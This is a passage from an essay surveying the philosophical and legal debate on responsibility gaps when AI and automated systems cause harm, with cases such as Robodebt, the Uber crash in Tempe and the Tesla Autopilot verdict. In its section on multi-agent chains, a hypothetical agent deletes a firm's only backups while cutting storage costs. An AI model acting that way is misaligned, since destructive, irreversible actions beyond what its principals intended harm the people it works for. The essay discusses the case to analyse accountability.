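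Matthias largely assumes the fourth premise and argues mainly for the second and third. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find her mistake and fix it, but a neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A system that keeps learning by trial and error also has to make some mistakes to improve, so its maker must allow them. He thought giving up such machines was unrealistic because fixed programs cannot cope with tasks like traffic control.

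He accepted that some accidents have no culprit. If a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He worried that learning machines would make such cases common.

One of Matthias's examples fits his argument badly. A program meant for rural clinics without a pathologist looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its makers designed it to miss very few cancers, which meant accepting more false alarms, and Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm. She may not deserve blame, but she chose that trade-off and could explain it to a healthy patient who was wrongly told he had cancer.

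### Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft identifies them correctly and bombs them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

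- The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commanding officer accepts a risk when she sends the weapon out, just as she does when she fires artillery that may land off target. But a shell does not choose where to land. The more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices.
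- The machine could be to blame only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but it is hard to believe that the robot would suffer in any way that mattered to a victim's family.

Sparrow adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use. He argues that an army fights justly only if it ensures that someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes, because killing people when no one can be responsible treats them "like vermin". He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

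Sparrow's argument applies only to some autonomous weapons. He accepts that those of his day were much like artillery, and that a machine with a full moral life could be responsible for itself. The problem arises with machines between these two, which he compares to child soldiers. Child soldiers make choices that their commanders do not control, but they are too young to bear full blame.

One objection is that most people would blame the commander who armed the child, and more severely than one who armed an adult. Sparrow can reply that they blame him for sending a child to war, rather than for a particular killing that he neither ordered nor foresaw. The argument then depends largely on whether it is enough to hold the commander responsible for sending the child, even if he is not responsible for the killing.

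### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, thinks that someone can be responsible for a machine's decision. He grants that responsibility requires control, and he uses a strict definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order and, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not.

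Suppose she sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets without radio contact. By this definition she does not control whether it bombs one particular lorry, because in a similar situation it might have chosen another target or none. But she does control whether a drone that may bomb something is over the region. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

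Unlike the killer, who wants somebody dead, the commander may have meant no harm to anyone protected by the laws of war. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who knows the danger but sends rangers to save an injured climber. Both the climber and a ranger die. The leader still has to answer for her decision, even if it was the right one.

The same reasoning applies to the claims office. If tests show that the program wrongly refuses one claimant in 100, a manager who runs 10,000 claims through it can expect about 100 wrongful refusals. She can't know that the woman with multiple sclerosis will be among them. Matthias dismissed statistics like these because they can't rule out errors, but they are enough for the manager to know that she is putting other people's income at risk.

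*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the manager of a car company can be to blame when a vehicle kills someone, partly because she put it on public roads knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour.

Defenders of the gap have a good reply, which is that taking a known risk is blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable. If the program wrongly refuses fewer people than the officers did, the manager may have been right to use it. In that case she has done nothing wrong, whereas an officer who skipped the neurologist's letter would have been at fault.

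They can also point out that someone responsible only for a risk is responsible for the same thing whether or not harm follows. Suppose two commanders launch identical drones on identical orders, and one drone kills forty men who were trying to surrender. On Himmelreich's account, both commanders controlled the same thing. Many philosophers would agree that luck should not affect how much blame a person deserves, but the families of the forty men may feel that nobody has answered for the deaths.

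Himmelreich also sets aside what the commander knew, which matters because controlling a risk is not enough to make her blameworthy if she had no way of knowing about it. Limiting where a machine operates can make it more predictable. Miller, an Australian philosopher, argues that even unpredictable, self-learning weapons can be acceptable under restricted conditions. A weapon that can attack only warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea would presumably surprise its commander less.

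### Answering for other people

Commanders and employers have always answered for people they cannot fully predict. Himmelreich cites a United States Army regulation that makes commanders responsible for whatever their command does or fails to do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military can use its chain of command to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons. In *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017), Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue more generally that people's everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to accommodate new technology.

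*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the United States defence institute DKI APCSS, adds that soldiers' decisions under stress have always been opaque. A machine can keep a detailed record of the information it used and the options it rejected, which would help investigators hold the commander to account. This is an advantage as long as the record is more than a language model's own account of its reasons.

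But human subordinates, unlike machines, can be blamed for what they do. When a soldier murders a prisoner, his commander is to blame if she ordered it, or if she could have prevented it and did not. If she trained him well and had no warning, the blame is his. If a machine takes his place, the commander is still faultless, but there is no soldier to blame. Similarly, an employer can be legally required to pay for an employee's carelessness without having been careless.

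Dogs are a better comparison, since a dog cannot be guilty either. If a gentle dog with a sensible owner suddenly bites a child, people expect the owner to apologise, pay the medical bills and buy a muzzle. Few of them are troubled that nobody was guilty.

Himmelreich noticed a similar difficulty. He defines a responsibility gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for something done by an agent that cannot be responsible, although a person who did the same thing would be. He notes in a footnote that this definition seems to cover animals too, and he hesitates to call gaps a problem in themselves.

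### Whether the gap is special to machines

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that a responsibility gap exists. As Danaher (2022) summarises his reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, there is no gap if people can trace responsibility for the harm to somebody. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target either, the demand for someone to blame was never legitimate, just as it would not be after a landslide. *Responsibility gaps and technology* reaches a related conclusion, that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility rather than in any advanced technology.

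Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), is willing to suppose that responsibility gaps occur but asks those who believe in them to say exactly when they occur and why they matter. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had already given one reason not to worry much about such gaps. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everybody took reasonable care, and people accept this if engineers have made the risk as low as the technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it. Simpson and Müller think the same standard should apply to robots.

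The best reply to Tigard is that the machine, unlike a landslide, does a job that a person used to do. The woman could have blamed the officer who did it, but the agency removed that officer to save money. If the woman's complaint now has no proper target, the agency caused that, and it seems too convenient for the agency to tell her that she has no legitimate grievance.

This objection works less well against the bridge example, because people also built the bridge for their own benefit. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object instead that engineers largely know what reasonable care involves when building a bridge, while nobody has settled what it involves for learning systems. If engineers set that standard themselves, they may sincerely conclude that they always met it. Partly for this reason, judges have become less willing to let doctors' opinions alone decide what counts as medical negligence.

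They also fear that people who can regularly escape blame will take less care. Königs is less worried about such consequences. Strict liability still gives companies a reason to be careful, although a rich company may pay damages instead of taking care.

### From the ordinary lift to the learning machine

Passenger lifts have run without attendants for decades without raising any such worry. A lift decides, in a loose sense, which floor to visit next and when to close its doors, and occasionally it hurts someone. But its rules are fixed, and inspectors know what can go wrong. If the doors crush a passenger's hand, investigators ask who designed the sensor, who serviced it and whether anyone skipped an inspection. Sometimes they find that everybody did their job properly, and people call it an accident. So full autonomy does not by itself create a responsibility gap. Matthias's argument does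 not apply to an ordinary lift, because its makers can predict what it will do.

Matthias discusses a lift that learns to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this incident, but it could easily have predicted that some passenger would one day wait too long. People can set limits within which a machine learns, and a fixed rule sending a lift to anyone who had waited five minutes would have prevented the incident.

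Matthias's robot dog is a harder case. He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's toy dog, that can change how it walks. It learns that galloping makes its battery last longer, gallops around a flat and injures a small child. Whether anyone could have foreseen this depends on how we describe it. Nobody foresaw the galloping, but a designer could have foreseen that a machine free to change how it moves might start moving faster.

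*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program with a similar problem. It seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but it was checking for snow in the background. The first engineers to see an error like this might have been honestly surprised. Anyone who trains such a program now knows that it may rely on something irrelevant, even if she cannot guess what.

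The claims program might learn to refuse files with a faint grey border because a clinic whose scanner left that border had mostly sent in weak claims. If the neurologist of the woman with multiple sclerosis uses the same model of scanner, the program would refuse her claim too. Although nobody could have guessed that the border would matter, the agency could have tested whether irrelevant features changed the program's answers, and it is to blame if it did not.

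If the agency ran every test known at the time and still missed the border, Matthias seems right that nobody deserves blame for her refusal, though a person who refused her because of a grey border would certainly deserve it. This responsibility gap is much smaller than the one he described. It also shrinks with experience, because after the first case other agencies know to look for the problem. But it may never close, because new kinds of machine will keep producing new kinds of failure.

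### Agents that pass work to other agents

Harms are harder to trace when AI agents carry out long tasks and assign parts of them to other agents. Suppose a firm tells its agent to reduce its storage costs. The agent gives part of the job to another company's agent, which gives part of that to a third. The third agent deletes the firm's only backups, even though everyone involved set a sensible goal.

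Medsker and Virmani would trace the deletion to the people who chose the agents' objectives and permissions. But there may be several such people at different companies, and each may have made only a small mistake or none. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations had this problem long before machine learning.

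Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of agents. At certain points an agent would have to accept full liability for whatever happened further down the chain, or stop and ask a person for new authority. A program has no money, so in practice a company would have to cover the agent's liability at each of these points.

Sometimes people want the machine to be hard to predict. In part of their experiments, Köbis and colleagues let participants delegate reporting die rolls to a machine by setting it a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Only 12 to 16 per cent of them were honest, compared with about 95 per cent of people who reported the rolls themselves. If someone chooses a vague goal to avoid knowing how the machine will reach it, her ignorance is deliberate and therefore a poor excuse.

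*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and divides it into two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The deleted backups show why a division like this would be useful. Someone might have been responsible even if investigators could not find out who. Or the only person able to stop the third agent might have worked for a company with no reason to care about the backups.

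### Accepting responsibility

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, an arrangement they call a "blank check".

Maximilian Kiener argues in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) that people can make themselves *answerable* for a machine's harm by declaring that they are, much as they can give consent by saying so. They can do this even after the harm has happened. He rejects the stronger claim that people can make themselves liable to blame and punishment in the same way.

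Kiener's version avoids the serious problem of punishing an innocent person. A general who volunteers for punishment does nothing wrong by volunteering, so she would still be innocent when punished. Answering for a harm, however, does not require guilt. If the head of the agency tells the woman that he will answer for the decision to refuse her, he takes on a duty to find out what happened, explain it to her and put it right.

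Sparrow could reply that this gives victims only part of what he thinks they deserve. He holds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were, and the general may have no reason to offer except that she trusted the weapon. The arrangement also depends on finding a volunteer, though an agency could make answerability a condition of the job. A manager who knew she would have to face claimants in person would probably test the program more carefully.

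### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that machines also threaten three other kinds of responsibility, so they describe four gaps. The table applies their division to the claims office.

| Gap | What is missing | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody was careless, but the woman lost her flat |
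| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to one another | The officer who clicked "approve" cannot tell the woman why |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and justify decisions to a public body | The agency cannot tell a tribunal how its contractor's program weighs evidence |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | The engineers think fairness is the agency's job, and the agency thinks it is a technical matter |

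Closing one gap can leave the others open. If engineers made the program's workings readable, the officer could explain the refusal, but that would not show that anybody could have foreseen it. Compensation would help the woman pay her rent but would not tell her or the tribunal what went wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "solutionism" for the belief that a new technical tool or legal rule can close all the gaps by itself.

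A government agency can also become less accountable to the public when it automates decisions, even if the program is simple and learns nothing. Much of the discretion that its caseworkers used to have passes to programmers and data analysts. They often work for private companies, which may refuse to disclose how their systems work.

Active responsibility differs from the other kinds because it comes before any harm. An engineer who thinks it is her job to ask what happens to people with unusual files may find the grey border in time, and then nobody needs to be blamed, compensated or given an explanation.

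### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is *meaningful human control*. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it means that people rather than computers should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observed that nobody had worked out in detail what this required. They proposed two necessary conditions:

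- *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently. The program that looked for snow fails this condition.
- *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly blame her for its effects.

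Drunk driving is a familiar example of tracing. A driver may be too drunk to control her car when she hits someone, but she is still responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A machine working alone could satisfy both, and a system could fail both even if an officer spends a minute reviewing each file. Rerunning the woman's file without the neurologist's letter partly tests tracking. The program fails if the letter should have decided the case but removing it doesn't change the decision. The program fails tracing if only the contractor understands it and only the manager realises that claimants may blame her for it, because tracing requires one person to understand both.

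Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the idea to the Uber crash in Arizona. The legal process concentrated on the safety driver, who could have braked. They also point to Uber, which chose to test unfinished technology on public roads, and the state authorities, who allowed this to attract technology companies. They ask, too, whether anyone had properly studied the abilities the job required and trained the driver in them.

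Meaningful human control is a standard for designing and choosing machines, and it does not show that someone is responsible for the ones people already use. If a system fails the standard, the advice is to change the system or not to use it that way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders currently meet the tracing condition for autonomous weapons. The condition may be even harder to meet for large AI models, whose abilities sometimes surprise their developers. A more modest requirement might be that somebody knows how much she does not know about the system and limits its use accordingly.

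The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons count. A program that rejects as many claims as it can might track a minister's wish to save money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are worth having, though almost everyone else in this debate assumes they are bad. He starts from *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict and a person does something regrettable whatever she decides. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and the time and equipment to save only one. She can calculate that the younger patient will probably live longer, but this does not remove her sense of having failed the other.

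Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. The doctor can persuade herself that the choice was not tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it and live with it. All three have drawbacks, and if she hands the choice to a colleague, the colleague has to live with it. A machine could make the choice without having to live with it. But this relieves the doctor only if people don't trace the decision back to a doctor afterwards, which means leaving the responsibility gap open. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worth doing.

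But an engineer who programs the machine to save whoever is likely to live longest has made the tragic choice in advance, much as Williamson did with his umbrella rule. Danaher acknowledges that designing such machines can be tragic too. A program that learned its preferences from past cases might spare everyone this choice, but few hospitals would want to defend it to the family of a patient who died.

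Most decisions that people give to machines are not tragic in his sense. The woman with multiple sclerosis met the legal test for disability, and the agency had no competing duty to refuse her. A responsibility gap in her case would only protect the agency from criticism, since nobody faced an impossible choice.

### Machines and corporations as responsible agents

The philosopher Christian List suggests that the machine itself might one day be responsible for its decisions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he compares AI systems with corporations, which many people already treat as responsible for what they do.

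In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that ran it, but a manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990, largely because prosecutors could not prove the offence against anyone senior enough. Philip Pettit, who has written about group agency with Christian List, argues that if only individuals can be responsible, cases like this can leave a "deficit in the accounting books". He would hold the company responsible if it faced a morally significant choice, could make judgements about the options, and had enough control to act on those judgements.

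None of these conditions requires a biological body or feelings, so List argues that an AI system could in principle meet them. Until one does, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if someone has agreed to take on the liability.

The main reply is that a corporation is made up of people. When a court fines a ferry company, its shareholders lose money, its directors may feel ashamed, and its staff start checking the doors. A program has no money or staff. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest version. Sparrow argues that a machine could be punished only if its suffering were real enough that people who had punished it by mistake would feel they had seriously wronged it.

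List can answer that a company, as distinct from its members, does not suffer either. Holding a machine responsible might consist of demanding its reasons, taking away its authority and retraining it. But engineers also take faulty lifts out of service and adjust them without blaming them. The response to the machine would be more than repair only if the machine changed because it understood that it had done wrong. List's conditions seem to require something close to this, though it would be difficult to tell such a machine from one that had only learned to apologise.

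Sparrow points out that a robot that met his stricter standard, and so could truly suffer punishment, would matter morally as much as a soldier does. Armies want robots partly so that they can fight without losing soldiers, but losing such a robot in battle would be as serious as a soldier's death.

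## Who is blamed and who answers in practice

Courts, employers and newspapers have to respond when a machine's decision causes harm, whatever philosophers conclude about responsibility gaps. Social scientists who study these responses argue that delegating decisions to machines moves power and blame between people. Often the people who shaped the outcome are hard to reach, so the blame goes to someone closer to it, or to nobody.

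### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned of this in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She expected that as computers took over important work, nobody would step forward to answer for more and more of the resulting harm. She gave four reasons:

- *Many hands.* Several teams write a program, often using other companies' code, so blame can be as hard to trace as in a chain of AI agents.
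- *"Bugs".* Programmers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, so a mistake that somebody could have prevented passes for bad luck.
- *The computer as scapegoat.* Once people can blame the computer, they tend to stop looking for a person. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- *Ownership without liability.* Software companies claim strong property rights in their products, while their licence terms deny responsibility for what the products do.

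Nissenbaum later argued with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, that machine learning has made all four barriers higher. For example, when one company adapts a model trained by another, more people contribute to the resulting system.

The excuse that bugs are inevitable has also become more plausible. In 1996 it was often just a way to dodge blame, but a statistical classifier really will get some cases wrong. If a program detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy and misses a patient's tumour, its developers can say it performed as promised. But as with Matthias's lung cancer program, people chose to accept those errors and can still explain why.

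Cooper and colleagues think these barriers come from how people build and sell software, so people can lower them. Many computer scientists, for example, treated discrimination by algorithms as a fault that developers should find and correct, rather than dismissing it as an unavoidable bug.

### From the caseworker to the system designer

When a government agency automates its decisions, it may also change who makes policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced this change in two Dutch agencies, one that awarded student grants and one that collected traffic fines.

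Grant officers once had a lot of freedom. They phoned students to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They could also be arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Other officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

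Computers were introduced in the 1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s, officers mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. By the late 1990s, students were increasingly entering the information themselves, so the clerks were disappearing too.

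Traffic fines were automated faster. Before 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let her off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the automated system, a camera recorded the number plate and a computer sent a fixed fine. At first the fines did not include the collection agency's telephone number.

Bovens and Zouridis see benefits in automating decisions. A computer is not influenced by seeing that an applicant came by car, and they cite research which found that expert systems improved the legal quality of decisions in similar agencies. But designers still had discretion, because they had to decide what vague words in the law meant and how to turn them into code. For example, a court later rejected the way the designers of the student grant system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses.

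A grant officer's superior signed her decisions, and students could appeal against them. Bovens and Zouridis ask who checks the designers of automated systems in the same way. They studied two agencies that handled huge numbers of similar cases under detailed rules, and they do not assume that teaching or nursing will change as those agencies did.

### Accountability sinks

Some organisations arrange their decisions so that a complaint cannot reach anyone who could act on it. Davies calls this an *accountability sink* in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). The decision passes to a rule book or standard procedure, and the people affected can no longer influence whoever wrote it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff. A guest arrives to find his room isn't ready. The clerk can offer him a voucher but not a room, and the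 executive who made the cut never hears his complaint.

In a much worse case that Davies describes, staff at Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam put 440 live ground squirrels into a shredder in 1999 because the animals had arrived from Beijing without import papers. A government department had ordered it. The airline, KLM, later called the order unethical and said that its employees had made an "assessment mistake" by obeying it. The only safeguard was that workers who normally followed instructions might refuse this one. A machine running the same procedure would have removed that safeguard, unless someone had foreseen such a case.

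Davies proposes that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this rule, the Australian assessors who cannot override the home care tool are not accountable for the funding levels it produces, even though they are the officials families meet. But the rule seems incomplete, because the head of a large agency may be able to change any decision without knowing why the program made it. A Working Library therefore suggests that accountability requires both the power to change a decision and the ability to explain it.

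In a later essay, *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies writes that managers create some accountability sinks to protect themselves, while others simply result from making decisions on an industrial scale.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the designers set a rule and other people had to answer for its results. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for a longer period, such as a year. The scheme divided that total evenly between the fortnights.

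Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and correctly receives $600 each time. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which the program averages to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $150. The program therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

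Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits precisely because they don't.

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Staff investigated the mismatches and could ask an employer for payroll records before deciding whether there was a debt. They examined about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt removed most of that work and left claimants to disprove the debt. If a claimant did not answer the letter, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, the system used the average. At its peak it sent about 20,000 letters a week. Like the Dutch fines, the early letters left out the telephone number of the team that could help.

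In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Some people who received debt notices killed themselves, and their mothers gave evidence to the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme.

Matthias's argument about learning machines does not apply here, because the program's results came from dividing by 26. Anyone could have predicted them, and some people did. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging was not lawful. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 to explain what was going wrong, but the scheme continued for more than two years.

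The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and blamed people rather than the software. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed a new law. Morrison rejected this finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible, did nothing of substance when she received information that the scheme was illegal. A sealed chapter referred other people for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

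Imposing consequences was harder than identifying those responsible. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then changed its mind in 2025. That year the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million on top of refunds and an earlier settlement of A$112 million. Taxpayers therefore bore most of the cost of answering for Robodebt. The public learned who was responsible only because a Royal Commission had the power to demand documents and question ministers.

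### The moral crumple zone

Blame eventually reached more senior people in the Robodebt case, but it often stops at the nearest operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues this from a series of accidents. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, a person who had limited control over it takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

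Her main example is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and gave much less attention to the design of the control room, or to the managers, who had known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the accident.

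Elish sees the same pattern in the coverage of Air France 447, which focused on the pilots' confusion. She doesn't claim it always happens. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The machine had wrongly indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so its operators had no sign of the fault. The accidents also became widely known only after investigators had spent months looking for the cause. She thinks crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, when few facts are available.

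The operators at Three Mile Island did switch off the pumps, so it is hard to say how much of the blame they received was undeserved, and Elish offers no way to measure it. Her concept of the moral crumple zone is more useful for predicting whom people will blame first than for deciding how much blame that person deserves.

An operator can also give a full explanation without being treated as the culprit. In 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles, Robin Lee Wascher, cleared an airliner to land on a runway where she had left a smaller plane waiting, and 35 people died. She told her supervisors what she thought had happened and later testified in detail. Nobody prosecuted her. Investigators looked instead at how the control tower worked, including its broken ground radar, and this probably made the airport safer than replacing one average controller with another would have.

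An essay on AIhub adds that operators lose credit as well as taking blame, because they correct small errors all day and other people attribute the resulting reliability to the AI. An agency that counts only the mistakes its officers miss would likewise overlook the ones they correct.

### Autopilots and cruise control

The law has helped to keep blame on operators. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) examines how American courts and regulators dealt with autopilots. From early on, newspapers described autopilots almost as replacements for the pilot. In 1947 a military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while its crew played cards. But under federal rules the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even when the autopilot is on.

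Courts have usually followed that principle. In a 1975 case, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the judge blamed the pilot for not using his autopilot. In a 1962 case, relatives of people killed in a crash argued that the crew had accidentally switched off an automatic system because its switch had no guard. The court held that the warnings in the manufacturer's manual were a sort of guard. Airlines sometimes lost to injured passengers, and manufacturers sometimes lost when there was clear evidence of a defect, but crashes often destroy such evidence.

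Safety certification works in a similar way. An autopilot that fails while the plane is cruising must leave the pilot three seconds to react after noticing the problem, or one second during an approach to land. Elish and Hwang know of no studies that support those figures. If the autopilot meets this standard and the plane still crashes, officially only the pilot has failed.

Motorists have also failed to shift blame to automation. Chrysler's 1958 brochure called cruise control "Auto-Pilot", according to Brookings' *Products liability and driverless cars*. When a New Jersey driver named Milton Packin argued in 1969 that the cruise control had been driving when he broke the speed limit, the court ruled that a motorist cannot escape a duty by delegating it to a device. That reasoning was sensible for Packin, who had set the speed himself, but it is less convincing for a system that steers,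 brakes and can disengage on its own.

Elish and Hwang expected the law to treat drivers of automated cars much as it had treated pilots, even while advertisements promised that the cars would drive themselves. They thought this would be unfair, because drivers get no comparable training and manufacturers know far more about the risks. They proposed that manufacturers be strictly liable unless they made clear to drivers how the system worked and when to take over.

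### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018 gave an early test of that prediction. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published in 2019, reconstructed what the car did:

- 5.6 seconds before the impact, its sensors detected Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road away from any crossing.
- Over the next four seconds, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change made it discard her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing.
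- 1.2 seconds before the impact, it recognised that a collision was imminent. It then waited a full second, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking.
- 0.2 seconds before the impact, it sounded an alert and began to slow down. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for about a third of the journey and looked up a second before the crash. Investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. Vasquez's lawyers said she had only been listening to a television show on that phone and was checking work messages on another.

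Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak supervision of testing among the contributing factors.

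The consequences were less evenly spread. Elish records that the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family that month. In 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

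Vasquez is not a perfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had one important job and was not doing it. But Uber also deserves blame, because it gave her a job that people do badly, as Bainbridge had pointed out, and removed the colleague who might have noticed that she was not doing it. Prosecutors nevertheless charged only Vasquez, and the settlement meant that no civil court had to decide how much of the fault was Uber's.

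### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver, George McGee. In April 2019 McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

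McGee accepted he had been careless and settled with the victims separately. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, since he had his foot on the accelerator and the car had told drivers to pay attention. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Cooper and colleagues had already cited Tesla's response to Autopilot crashes as a case of "the human user as scapegoat". Burke Robertson (2024) had argued more generally that when a person and a machine share the driving, the person should not bear all the liability.

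The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

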